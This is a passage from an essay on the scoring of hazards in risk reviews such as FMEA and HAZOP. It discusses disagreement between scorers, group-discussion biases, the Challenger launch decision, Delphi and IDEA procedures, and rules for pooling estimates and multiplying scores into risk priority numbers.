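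Seventeen of the 34 failures met that test, and ten had a difference of 7 points or more. These differences make the disagreement look worse than it is because they compare only the highest and lowest scores in the team. With seven people, there is a good chance that somebody gives an unusual answer, and each failure had three scores on which that could happen. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 6 points among seven people corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. That is still a lot on a ten-point scale, and a hospital that had asked only one of the seven would not have known about the disagreement.

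At the meeting, members found out why many of their scores differed. They had pictured different versions of the same failure, some severe but rare and others milder but more frequent. For example, a planner can make an error in the tissue density that the software uses to calculate the dose. The effect is small if the planner fails to correct for a pocket of gas, but large if the planner treats a lung as solid tissue. Nobody had scored either version wrongly, and averaging their scores would have produced a score for a failure none had in mind.

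To resolve this, the team either agreed on one version of the failure or split it in two. It split errors in positioning the patient by size. An error of less than 5 mm got a severity of 4 and an occurrence of 9, while a larger one got a severity of 5 and an occurrence of 3. For errors in outlining the tumour, the team scored only the most severe version. Gilmore and Rowbottom later rescored a subtler version, which is less harmful but more common and harder to notice. Its *risk priority number* (RPN), the product of the three scores, was 240, twice that of the version the team had chosen.

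People in different professions can also disagree about a failure even when they understand it the same way. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025) analysed a treatment in Singapore that switches on the proton beam only while a gold marker near the tumour is in the planned position. Three medical physicists scored 96 failures. Three radiation therapists, the staff who treat the patients, scored the 47 from the feasibility assessment and the treatment itself.

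Koh and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. The physicists agreed well on severity at every stage (0.83 to 0.95), but less consistently on occurrence (0.56 to 0.89) and detectability (0.58 to 0.95). When Koh and colleagues added the therapists' scores for the treatment stage, agreement fell from 0.80 to 0.46 on occurrence and from 0.89 to 0.30 on detectability. In the feasibility assessment, agreement on detectability fell from 0.95 to 0.39.

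There is no figure for the therapists alone, so these values don't show whether the therapists disagreed with the physicists or with each other. The published averages help to answer this for the six failures that appear in both the physicists' ten highest RPNs and the ten highest for all six scorers. Each profession had three scorers, so the therapists' average is twice the overall average minus the physicists' average. In the table below, a high detectability score means that the failure is hard to notice.

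| Failure | Detectability, physicists | Detectability, therapists (calculated) | RPN, physicists | RPN, all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient breathes irregularly | 6 | 3 | 207 | 142 |
| Staff miscalculate the total marker shift | 8 | 4 | 204 | 126 |
| Patient moves after the positioning scan | 9 | 3 | 187 | 104 |
| Marker shift exceeds the permitted limit | 8 | 2 | 184 | 120 |
| Patient's body has changed shape | 6 | 1 | 170 | 95 |
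| Machine calculates the wrong marker shift | 9 | 7 | 149 | 100 |

The therapists rated all six failures as easier to notice than the physicists did, by about four points on average. The real gap is probably smaller, because this table includes only failures that the physicists scored highly. Still, the difference between the professions looks consistent rather than random.

The gap also affects what the hospital would do. Koh and colleagues treat an RPN of up to 125 as acceptable, though they note that the limit is arbitrary. All six failures exceed it on the physicists' scores, but four fall below it once the therapists' scores are included. The therapists operate the machine and may well be right that they would see a patient move, but they may also be too confident in their own attention. Koh and colleagues suggest that the professions understand the quality checks differently, and point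 out that the centre had treated only 15 patients this way, so nobody had much experience. They recommend scoring individually first, then discussing the high-risk steps and the large disagreements as a group.

Comparing scores in this way can't reveal an error that everybody shares. At the British hospital, staff had reported 38 incidents over two years, and Gilmore and Rowbottom concede that the team's agreed frequencies look too high by comparison. The reports were voluntary, so the true number of incidents was probably larger. Thirteen of the 38 matched no failure on the team's list, mostly because the team had not considered delays and scheduling problems.

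### Losing the first round

Some teams score independently but then discard most of the information this gives them. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, Bry, Tran and colleagues (2026) examined a system that uses cameras to follow a patient's skin and check the patient's position. Two physicists independently scored the 38 failures. The team then discussed the discrepancies until it agreed, but did not formally record or analyse them as a measure of how much scorers vary.

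Bry and colleagues print the gap between the two physicists' RPNs for each of the nine highest-ranked failures, and it ranges from 0 to 66. The physicists differed on eight of the nine, and the same physicist gave the higher figure on seven of those eight. That physicist apparently scores more harshly, so a different choice of physicist could have made the list of serious failures longer or shorter.

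The list included every failure with an RPN of at least 100. The last one on it, importing the wrong image of the patient's surface, had an RPN of exactly 100 and a gap of 65, so one physicist had almost certainly scored it well above the cut-off and the other well below. The physicists may have had similar disagreements about failures that ended up just under 100. The hospital would most want to look at those again, because it left them out of the detailed analysis.

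In *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), nine staff at a Chinese hospital, all trained in the criteria, independently scored 30 ways in which doctors might fail to get a laboratory sample before prescribing antibiotics. Differences were then settled at a meeting, and the paper gives only the final figures. The abstract gives the lack of proactive alerts to clinicians a risk priority number of 140, but the results table gives it 70. Two other figures in the table, 146 and 158, cannot be the product of three whole numbers between 1 and 10. Half points or a late revision might explain these discrepancies, but readers can't check without the nine sets of scores.

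Keeping the first-round scores takes very little work. Somebody has to save the forms before the discussion starts and report the lowest, middle and highest scores next to the agreed one. A later reader can then see whether the team agreed from the start or some members had to be persuaded, which the HAZOP worksheets described earlier don't show.

### Decision hygiene and its limits

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the term *decision hygiene* for procedures that reduce noise without anyone first identifying a particular error. In McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony compares it to washing your hands, because you never find out which disease you avoided. Independent scoring is one of the main procedures. Sibony says that three colleagues who each write down an inflation forecast will give very different answers, but if the boss speaks first, the others will gradually move towards her figure.

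Kahneman adds that a case conference, where professionals meet to discuss a case, would be an ideal opportunity to measure noise if everybody judged the case beforehand. Usually one person prepares the case and the others converge on that person's view. A hazard review has the same weakness when the leader circulates a worksheet with the scores already filled in.

The evidence that professionals disagree more than they realise is fairly strong. The authors recommend a *noise audit*, in which an organisation gives the same case to many people who do the same job and measures how far their answers differ. Nobody needs to know the right answer. At an insurance company, executives expected differences of about 10% between underwriters and found about 55%. At an investment firm, the valuations of any two analysts differed by 44% on average. (On a frequency scale with tenfold bands, that would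 count as close agreement.)

These audits show that noise exists, but not that decision hygiene makes hazard scores more accurate. Testing that would require comparing the scores with what later happened. Kahneman called the book premature and said he would have liked 15 or 20 years to work on it.

A more basic objection is that some scoring questions may have no right answer. John Kay (2021), in his review of *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass R. Sunstein, describes the book's world as one of "bullseyes waiting to be hit", in which decision problems have correct answers that fallible people miss. This assumption seems fair for frequency, even if nobody will ever learn the true figure for Tank 912. The number of deaths in an explosion is also a factual matter. But whether one permanent disability is worse than ten broken arms is not, and two people who rank them differently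 haven't necessarily made an error. The form should therefore ask how many people would be hurt and how badly, and leave the ranking to whoever is responsible for the severity scale.

Kahneman accepts part of this. He defines noise as unwanted variability and told Nesterak that people with different expertise who each judge part of a problem should not all give the same answer. The physicists and therapists in Singapore may be an example.

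Staff time is a more practical worry. The British FMEA took 29.5 hours of it, 14 of them the facilitator's. Members spent about an hour and a half each on reviewing the material and scoring it, and the meeting lasted two hours. The total was less than for the other FMEAs that Gilmore and Rowbottom cite, which took between 30 and 258 hours. Scoring first probably saved time in the meeting too, since the team could concentrate on the 17 failures with large differences in scores instead of going through all 34.

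Collecting independent scores for every line of a long HAZOP would be excessive. Sibony agrees that reducing noise is not always worthwhile, and gives the price of a company takeover as a case where it probably is. For a chemical works, the equivalent might be the few hazards that already go to an analyst. A company that doesn't know whether it has a noise problem could have five people independently score ten scenarios in an afternoon, and extend the practice only if the scores differ by more than a band or so.

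The last objection is that many people on a review team don't know enough to score everything. Averaging works best when the scorers are about equally good. Suppose one scorer is an expert with a standard deviation of 0.5 and four others have standard deviations of 1.5, all with unrelated errors. The average of the five has a standard deviation of 0.61, so the company would do better to ask the expert alone. Adding a second expert instead of the four others would lower the standard deviation to 0.35.

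Sibony similarly advises organisations to pick better judges where they can, because these people tend to be less biased and less noisy. They are hard to identify, since seniority is a poor guide to who has been freeing a stuck gauge by hand. It seems sensible to let people leave a score blank and to ask what they based their answers on. Koh and colleagues took a similar approach by asking the therapists about only two of the seven stages.

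Someone who leaves the score blank can still write down a fact that the others need. Someone who misreads the scenario when working alone has nobody to correct him. Before the deadline, scorers can send questions to the facilitator, who answers them for everybody without revealing any scores. This will catch the misunderstandings people are aware of, but the British team discovered that its members had pictured different failures only when they met and asked each other why their scores were so far apart.

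## Discussing the scores and scoring again

Once all the forms are in, the facilitator can average the scores and stop there, or bring the scorers together to find out why they differ. Unlike averaging, a discussion can correct mistakes and misreadings and pass on something only one person knows, such as how often the gauge on Tank 912 sticks.

The drawback is that people who have talked tend to share their errors. If the five scorers in the earlier example talk until they agree on one number, there is nothing left to average. If their errors were unrelated, the discussion has to cut the typical error from tenfold to threefold just to match the average of their original scores. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, cutting it to sixfold would be enough.

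Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014), in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, asked 146 Romanian students to imagine surviving a plane crash in northern Canada and rank 12 items by their importance for survival, first alone and then in 48 groups of about three. The groups' rankings were 0.21 points further from an expert ranking than their average member's, and 5.5 points further than their best member's. The comparison with the best member is harsh, since nobody knew in advance who that was. But on this measure, the mean of the members' rankings can never do worse than the average member and usually does better, so averaging the rankings would probably have given a better result than the typical group reached.

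### Deferring to the harshest reviewer

Haber, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues (2021) think they got better results from discussion in *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*. They reviewed published studies of policies such as stay-at-home orders. Three reviewers, chosen at random from a pool of 23, independently judged whether each study's design could show the policy's effect. They answered "no", "mostly no", "mostly yes" or "yes", then read each other's reviews and agreed on a rating.

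The independent ratings agreed poorly. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16 for the overall rating, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.59 for whether the study had plotted its outcome over time, which a reviewer can check by looking, but only 0.15 for whether other changes could explain the result.

In 21 of the 27 fully assessed studies, the consensus equalled the lowest of the individual ratings. In the other six it was one step higher. Haber and colleagues read this as strong evidence that discussion exposes flaws that reviewers miss when they work alone. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the milder reviewers gave way to the harshest one, whether or not that reviewer had a good point.

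Majority voting is a less likely explanation. If three people pick from four ratings at random, the middle rating equals the lowest about a third of the time, or in nine of 27 studies. Real reviewers agree a little more often than random picks would, but probably not often enough to reach 21 studies.

The other two explanations are hard to separate because the reviewers' instructions made one serious flaw enough to fail a study. A group should therefore have settled on the lowest rating whenever the flaw behind it was real. Some groups clearly did not adopt the lowest rating automatically, since they settled on a higher one in six cases and called in a fourth reviewer in two. In the journal version, Haber (2022) concedes that stronger opinions may have carried more weight, but expects that choosing each group's chair at random largely prevented this. A randomly chosen chair seems a weak safeguard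 against a forceful colleague.

Reviewers working alone gave a passing rating 45% of the time, while only four of the 27 studies that the groups discussed, or 15%, passed by consensus. The consensus pass rate for all studies was 11%, but comparing that with 45% overstates the drop. The 11% includes nine studies that failed automatically because of their type of design, and the 45% leaves them out.

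A second private rating after the discussion would have helped to show whether reviewers were persuaded or merely deferred. Those who had come to see the flaw would still give a low rating, while those who had deferred might return to their original scores. A stronger test would include both sound studies and studies with known flaws, to see whether the groups could tell them apart.

If a hazard panel defers to its harshest scorer because that feels safe, a hazard will look worse merely because more people have scored it. If individual errors have a standard deviation of one band, the highest of three frequency scores is on average 0.85 bands too high, a factor of seven, and the highest of five is 1.16 bands too high, a factor of nearly 15. The company might then spend its money on the wrong hazard.

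### Facts that only one person knows

Perhaps the best reason to hold a discussion is that members can share what only they know, but groups are bad at this. The standard experiment is the *hidden profile*, in which group members together have enough information to identify the best option, but each member's own information favours a worse one.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave groups of four students descriptions of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read the full descriptions. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and each person got a different two. Stasser and Titus also divided the information about B and C to make one or both look better than A. The students knew that others in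 their group might have read different facts.

| What members read | Members who preferred A before talking | Groups that chose A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 67% | 15 of 18 |
| Part, arranged to favour B | 25% | 5 of 21 |
| Part, arranged to split support between B and C | 21% | 2 of 17 |

If all four members of a group had mentioned their two good points about A, the group would have had the full list. Most groups evidently did not do this. All seven groups that chose A despite the divided information had at least two members who preferred A at the start.

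Groups are more likely to discuss facts that all their members know, partly because more people can mention them. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. People also tend to argue for the option they already favour, so the facts against it are less likely to come up.

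A hazard review could produce a hidden profile without anybody arranging one. Suppose four reviewers all know the same three reassuring facts about a tank, and each also knows a different worrying one. Each reviewer has three reasons for a low score and one against. Together they have three reasons for it and four against, but they will probably discuss the reassuring facts several times and never mention some of the worrying ones.

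A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod covered 65 hidden-profile studies with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned about two standard deviations more shared facts than unshared ones. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. If that figure compares odds, as is common in meta-analyses, a success rate of 80% would fall to about 33%.

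Motivation does not seem to be the main problem. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants for choosing the best candidate, and their groups still did worse than chance. Groups also don't have to stop discussing what everyone knows, since Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected decision quality.

Scoring privately first does not solve the problem either. Stasser and Titus had everyone record a preference privately before and after the discussion, much like a panel that scores, discusses and rescores. In the groups whose information favoured B, support for B rose from 61% to 75%.

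An early score may even make matters worse. In an experiment reported in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, people received partial information about job candidates and then read a discussion that included all the facts. They still hardly ever identified the best candidate, apparently because they judged new facts by how well they fitted their first preference. This is a good reason for a group to collect the evidence in a meeting before anyone chooses a band, as suggested earlier.

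Researchers design hidden profiles to mislead, so these failure rates don't measure how often real reviews go wrong. Concentrating on the facts that everyone knows does little harm when those facts point to the right answer, but a panel cannot tell from its own discussion whether they do.

### First numbers, senior people and extreme views

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have just seen or heard. In 1974 Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. A colleague's estimate should influence people more than a wheel does, since it contains some information, but people can easily give it too much weight.

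Suppose the first of five scorers speaks, and each of the others then gives a number halfway between the speaker's and their own. The average then gives the first speaker a weight of 60% and the others 10% each, though the first speaker may be no more likely to be right. If each person's own error is typically tenfold and unrelated to the others', the average is out by a factor of about 4.3, compared with 2.8 if they had scored independently. This can happen without anyone misleading the others.

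Rank has a similar effect. In 1954 the psychologist E. Paul Torrance published a study of American bomber crews, each with a pilot, a navigator and a gunner, who solved problems alone and then together. On an arithmetic puzzle, crews nearly always adopted the right answer if the pilot had it, but only about six times in ten if the gunner did, although pilots have no obvious advantage at such puzzles. In a hazard review, the person who knows the gauge best is more likely to be junior than senior.

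Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call *group polarisation*. Members hear new arguments, most of which support the majority's view because most speakers hold it. When Stasser and Titus gave everyone full information, support for the best candidate rose from 67% to 85% during discussion, so polarisation helps when the group starts out right.

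Early research, beginning with James Stoner's in 1961, concentrated on a shift towards risk. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* combines 126 effect sizes from 33 articles, and the overall tendency is towards risk, though the individual findings are mixed. It's unclear how far this applies to hazard scoring, because someone can become more willing to take a gamble without changing their estimate of the odds.

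### The *Challenger* teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers at three sites held a teleconference about whether to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was unusually cold for Florida. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings in the rockets' joints too stiff to seal them. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Engineers had found soot behind a seal after that launch.

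Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected strongly. They said the evidence on temperature was inconclusive and that hot gas had also got past a seal on a warm day. One said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the advice of the contractor, Thiokol. The company asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for about thirty.

Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated their case to their own managers. Then Jerald Mason, the most senior person in the room, said it was time for a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers did not poll the engineers before agreeing to recommend launching. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

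The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, found that the participants had made the wrong comparison by concentrating on flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. Nearly all the flights without damage had taken place in warm weather. Every launch below 61°F (16°C) had shown heat damage to the seals, compared with four of the 21 launches at or above that temperature. The records were available, and spending an hour on them might have achieved more than spending it arguing about the recommendation.

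Many writers treat the decision as an example of *groupthink*. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced that theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), using cases such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. In his account, members of a close-knit group want unanimity so much that they stop examining the alternatives properly. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and pressure anyone who dissents. In 1991 Gregory Moorhead, Richard Ference and Chris Neck applied a revised version of the theory to *Challenger*.

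The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejects this explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The 34 participants worked for two organisations in three places and were not a close-knit group, and several objected openly. In her account, engineers and managers were following accepted rules. Over several years, they had found damage to the seals, analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flown again, and each decision became the precedent for the next. She calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. On the night before the launch, the rules required a quantitative argument for changing an accepted judgement, and the engineers had mainly a few observations and a well-founded worry.

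I think Vaughan's account fits the whole history better, because the decision's main assumptions were years old by the time of the call. The half-hour at Thiokol looks more like the pressure on dissenters that Janis described, though deference to rank explains it without requiring a close-knit group. A 1977 laboratory experiment by Matie Flowers supports that explanation. Groups whose leaders stated their own view early proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts, but how well the members knew each other made little difference.

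The two accounts suggest different remedies. Janis wanted leaders to withhold their preferences at the start and to assign someone to criticise the plan. These measures would do little about a shared rule that requires engineers to prove a launch unsafe. An organisation with such a rule has to change what it accepts as evidence and who bears the burden of proof.

Private scores might have preserved a record of the disagreement at Thiokol, though they would not have revealed it, because everyone on the call already knew about it. The senior NASA officials who made the final launch decision never learned that Thiokol had first recommended waiting. A sheet with the engineers' scores would at least have been harder to leave out of what they were told than a conversation.

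### Delphi and the nominal group technique

The Delphi method removes almost all discussion. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s and used it to ask seven experts about bombing targets. A facilitator sends out a questionnaire, and the experts answer without knowing who else said what. The facilitator then returns a summary of the answers, ideally with the reasons behind the unusual ones, and the experts answer again. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much, and the result is usually the median of the last round.

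In *Enhancing patient care quality and safety under the hospital-wide "One Bed" model*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a version of Delphi for an FMEA at a Chinese hospital that places patients in other departments' wards when their own is full. Twelve staff independently and anonymously scored 15 possible failures. They saw the mean and standard deviation of each score, met to discuss the failures whose scores differed widely, and then scored again. The scores had stabilised after two rounds.

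Li and colleagues treat stable scores as consensus, but people can stop changing their minds without being right. They do not test whether the second round was more accurate than the first. From a mean and a standard deviation, a scorer can see that his score is unusual but not why the others disagree, so a supervisor with good reason for his band 4 might move towards band 2. Discussing large gaps helps with this but makes the scoring somewhat less anonymous.

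The *nominal group technique*, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven introduced in 1971, keeps everyone in one room but limits when they can talk. Members first write down their ideas in silence. The leader then goes round the table, collecting one idea from each person at a time, and writes them all up without debate. The group discusses each idea to clarify it, and then everyone ranks or scores the ideas privately.

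This suits finding hazards particularly well, and resembles the earlier suggestion that a HAZOP team write down causes before anybody speaks. It also gives junior members as many turns as senior ones. It is less suited to estimating a frequency, because the standard procedure has no private score before the discussion, and a leader who wants to see how much the discussion changed people's scores has to add one.

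### IDEA and SSHAC

The IDEA protocol combines private estimates with open discussion. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and Australian researchers developed it largely for questions in ecology and biosecurity. For the frequency of an explosion at Tank 912, it would work like this:

1. *Investigate.* Each person studies the evidence alone and answers four questions in a fixed order: the lowest plausible frequency, the highest, the best estimate, and how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. Asking for the extremes first is meant to stop people anchoring on their own best estimate.
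2. *Discuss.* The facilitator shows everybody's estimates without names. The group compares reasons and evidence, and clears up any differences in how people read the question. It does not try to agree on a number.
3. *Estimate.* Each person privately answers the four questions again.
4. *Aggregate.* The facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

Engineers assess earthquake hazards at nuclear sites with a much more elaborate procedure, named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute both used experts to estimate the hazard at sites in the eastern United States, and their results differed widely. The committee concluded in its 1997 report that many of the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical.

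It set out four levels of study, with more people and more review at each one. A level 3 study goes roughly as follows:

1. The sponsor appoints a team of evaluators, who will make the judgements, and a separate panel of peer reviewers, who watch from the beginning.
2. At the first workshop, the evaluators identify the questions that most affect the hazard, and specialists present the available data.
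3. At the second, *proponents* argue for competing models of how earthquakes occur or how the ground shakes, and the evaluators question them.
4. The evaluators build a preliminary model that gives a weight to each credible alternative, and analysts calculate the hazard from it.
5. At the third workshop, the evaluators see which of their judgements matter most to the result, and defend or revise them.
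6. The team documents its final model, and the peer reviewers report on both the reasoning and the process.

At level 4, each evaluator on a panel makes a separate assessment, and a facilitator combines the assessments. At both levels, the aim is a range of results that represents the defensible interpretations of the data, suitably weighted, so nobody has to pretend to agree.

The most useful idea for an ordinary hazard review is to separate the roles of proponent and evaluator. A proponent may argue hard for one model, but an evaluator has to consider all of them fairly, and people must make clear which role they are playing. At Thiokol, Lund had to switch from evaluator to proponent when he went from judging the evidence to defending a schedule.

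A level 3 or 4 SSHAC study can take years, which is hard to justify for anything much smaller than a nuclear site. Its accuracy is also nearly impossible to check, because the earthquakes that matter may occur only once in 10,000 years. The case for SSHAC therefore depends on whether the reasoning in its studies is thorough and open to inspection.

### Does scoring again improve accuracy?

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi was more accurate than the plain average of independent estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. They found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

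That is a reasonably good record, although a count of wins doesn't show how large the improvements were. Rowe and Wright also note that many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, with only simple statistical feedback. Real Delphi panels consist of specialists who can share the reasons for their judgements, so the experiments may well underestimate what the method can do.

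Showing people each other's scores without the reasons behind them can do little or nothing to improve accuracy. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues at ETH Zurich asked 144 students to estimate facts such as population density several times. When the students could see each other's estimates, their answers converged, but the group did not become more accurate. A panel whose scores converged in this way would be more confident without being more accurate.

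The evidence for IDEA is more encouraging. In a 2018 study by Victoria Hemming and colleagues, 76 people in eight groups estimated 14 future quantities and events on the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers later compared the estimates with what happened. The pooled estimates nearly always beat the individual ones, and the second round improved both individual and group judgements. Part of the benefit came from removing ambiguity in the questions, which matches what the British hospital team found. However, participants were estimating outcomes that could be observed within months, not rare disasters.

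The repliCATS project used IDEA to predict whether social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Hannah Fraser and colleagues reported in 2023 that its predictions were right 84% of the time in a validation test. This shows that groups using IDEA can make good predictions, but it doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the discussion.

The most striking result in favour of discussion comes from Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018). They asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Everyone answered alone, then groups of five discussed some of the questions and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers.

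The groups never spoke to each other, so averaging could still cancel out some of their errors. The result therefore doesn't show that a single group should talk until it agrees. A company with 12 suitable people could copy the design by having three panels of four discuss the scenario separately, then averaging their results. This might work better than one meeting of 12, where most people would spend most of the time listening. It is not known whether the advantage carries over from questions about the Eiffel Tower to judgements about tank explosions.

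### Running the discussion

Before the meeting, the facilitator should ask everyone to write down the facts they think are relevant to the score, especially any that others may not know. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary of the hidden-profile research, reports that people who try to recall relevant information beforehand are more likely to mention what only they know. The facilitator can then read the facts out, so that a junior operator doesn't have to interrupt the chief engineer to raise one.

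The meeting should start with the widest gaps between scores, because these are the most likely to come from a misreading or a missing fact, and the group may run out of time or patience before finishing the list. But a narrow gap does not prove that a score is right, since the groups in the hidden-profile experiments often agreed on the wrong candidate. It would be sensible to discuss a few of the most severe scenarios even if everybody gave them the same score.

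For each scenario, the facilitator first checks that people scored the same event. People then give their reasons before anyone defends a number. Others can check or challenge a reason such as "The gauge sticks about once a week", but if they hear only "I'd say band 4", they can do little except copy it. The people with the highest and lowest scores should both explain their reasoning, because if only the outlier has to, the discussion becomes pressure on that person to conform.

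The most senior person should speak last, and preferably not chair the discussion. This won't remove the effect of rank if everyone already knows what the boss thinks. In that case it may be better for the boss to submit a form like everyone else and stay out of the discussion.

If nobody disagrees, a leader can ask someone to argue the other side, as Primatech suggests. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups using a formal advocacy procedure discussed more information than groups that talked freely. Groups with a devil's advocate in *Uncovering hidden profiles* made better decisions but had more personal conflict. The extra conflict may be worth accepting for a major hazard, though probably not for every line of a worksheet.

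Finally, everyone scores again in private, with no obligation to agree. Anyone who changes their score by a band or more writes down why. "I didn't know the switch's padlock was missing" is a good reason. If three people move towards the plant manager's score and none of them can give a fact or an argument for the change, the facilitator should keep both sets of scores and be suspicious of the new agreement.

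## Combining the scores into one result

After the second round of scoring, the facilitator has five private scores for Tank 912, and the company usually wants a single score. The panel can agree on one by talking, or somebody can calculate one from the five. *Fifteen years of expert judgement at TUDelft* (Goossens, Cooke and colleagues, 2008) calls the first method behavioural aggregation and the second mathematical aggregation. Teams often mix the two. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* (2024) quotes the standard guidance on FMEA in radiotherapy, in which nine people each gave an estimate, discussed all the estimates and then pooled them.

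### Agreed and calculated rankings

The most direct comparison comes from Guerrero and Bradley (2013), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*. They looked at three ways to rank the failures in an FMEA: one person ranks them alone, a group agrees on a ranking, or someone calculates a ranking from the members' individual ones without discussion. Groups did better than individuals, and the calculated rankings did as well as the agreed ones.

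If that holds in general, a company can skip the meeting at this stage without losing accuracy. Guerrero and Bradley see this as especially useful when a product's designers work in different places or for different firms. But "as well as" may overstate the result, because an experiment can easily miss a moderate difference. The result also concerns only the ranking of failures, and a team still has to find them first.

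*Failure mode and effects analysis* (Ashley and Armitage, 2010) showed that different scoring procedures gave different hazard scores and priorities. Such differences don't show which procedure was right, and two procedures can be equally accurate overall but rank different failures first.

To find out, someone needs a correct answer to compare the scores with, and real reviews rarely have one. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* suggests that a radiotherapy clinic could get part of that answer by using its own quality-control data to estimate how often a failure occurs and how easily staff detect it. The same approach would work for the gauge on Tank 912 but not for the explosion.

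### Rules for pooling

Calculating a pooled score means choosing a rule, and the choice can matter more than it appears from the arithmetic. Suppose the five scorers estimate that an overflow at Tank 912 would end in an explosion once in 800, 500, 500, 200 and 5 years. The last estimate comes from the supervisor who has been freeing the gauge by hand.

| Rule | Calculation | Pooled score |
| --- | --- | --- |
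| Median | Take the middle estimate | Once in 500 years |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the five yearly frequencies and take the fifth root | Once in 182 years |
| Arithmetic mean | Add the five yearly frequencies and divide by five | Once in 24 years |
| Worst case | Take the highest frequency | Once in 5 years |

The same five forms give results that differ by a factor of 100, or two bands on the matrix.

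The *median* would be the same if the supervisor had written "once in 150 years". This protects the result from typing errors and misread questions, but it also discards what the supervisor knows. The median depends only on the order of the scores, so it works even on a severity scale where nobody can say whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9.

The *arithmetic mean* goes to the other extreme, since the supervisor's estimate makes up 95% of the total. A good argument for using it is that if one of the five estimates is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one, the mean is the expected number of explosions per year. But if the supervisor was thinking of all overflows, not just those that explode, his mistake almost entirely determines the result. Someone who mistakenly averages the intervals (800, 500, 500, 200 and 5 years) instead of the frequencies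 will get once in 401 years, which is about 17 times rarer.

The *geometric mean* is the ordinary mean on a logarithmic scale, so it fits the earlier calculations about how averaging reduces noise. It treats an estimate that is ten times too high and one that is ten times too low as equal errors that cancel. A company that would suffer far more from the underestimate may not want that. The method also fails if anyone answers "never", because a single zero makes the result zero.

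The *worst case* makes sense for choosing which scenarios to look at again, but it is a poor basis for ranking them because the score tends to rise as the panel grows. The same happens when a panel defers to its harshest reviewer.

*Performance weighting* gives more weight to people who have proved more accurate. In the best-known version, by Goossens's co-author Roger Cooke, the scorers first answer questions to which the facilitator knows the answers. For Tank 912, these might be about the failure rates of ten other instruments on the site. For each question, scorers give a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time. They earn weight if about eight of their ten ranges contain the true value and the ranges are narrow enough to be informative.

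A ten-question test doesn't separate good scorers from bad ones very well. Someone whose ranges contain the true value 80% of the time will still get six or fewer right about one time in eight, and someone whose ranges contain it only half the time will get seven or more right about one time in six. Also, a person who knows how often instruments fail may know little about how petrol vapour behaves.

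Some teams weight experts' scores without testing the experts. *Application of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2024), a study of the front pages of medical records in China, based each expert's weight on professional title, work experience and familiarity with FMEA. Experience probably has some value, but weighting by professional title would reduce the influence of people like the supervisor.

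None of these rules solves the problem with the five scores above. If one scorer still estimates once in 5 years after the discussion and another estimates once in 800, they probably disagree about something the company could check. Spending an afternoon testing the tank's backup switch would be more useful than debating whether to use the geometric mean.

### Multiplying severity, occurrence and detectability

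An FMEA combines scores first across people and then across the three ten-point scales, usually by multiplying the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000.

Shebl and colleagues argue that this multiplication is invalid because the scales are *ordinal*. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. They give an example of two failures with the same RPN:

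| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN | RPN with one more point of severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild but common | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 |
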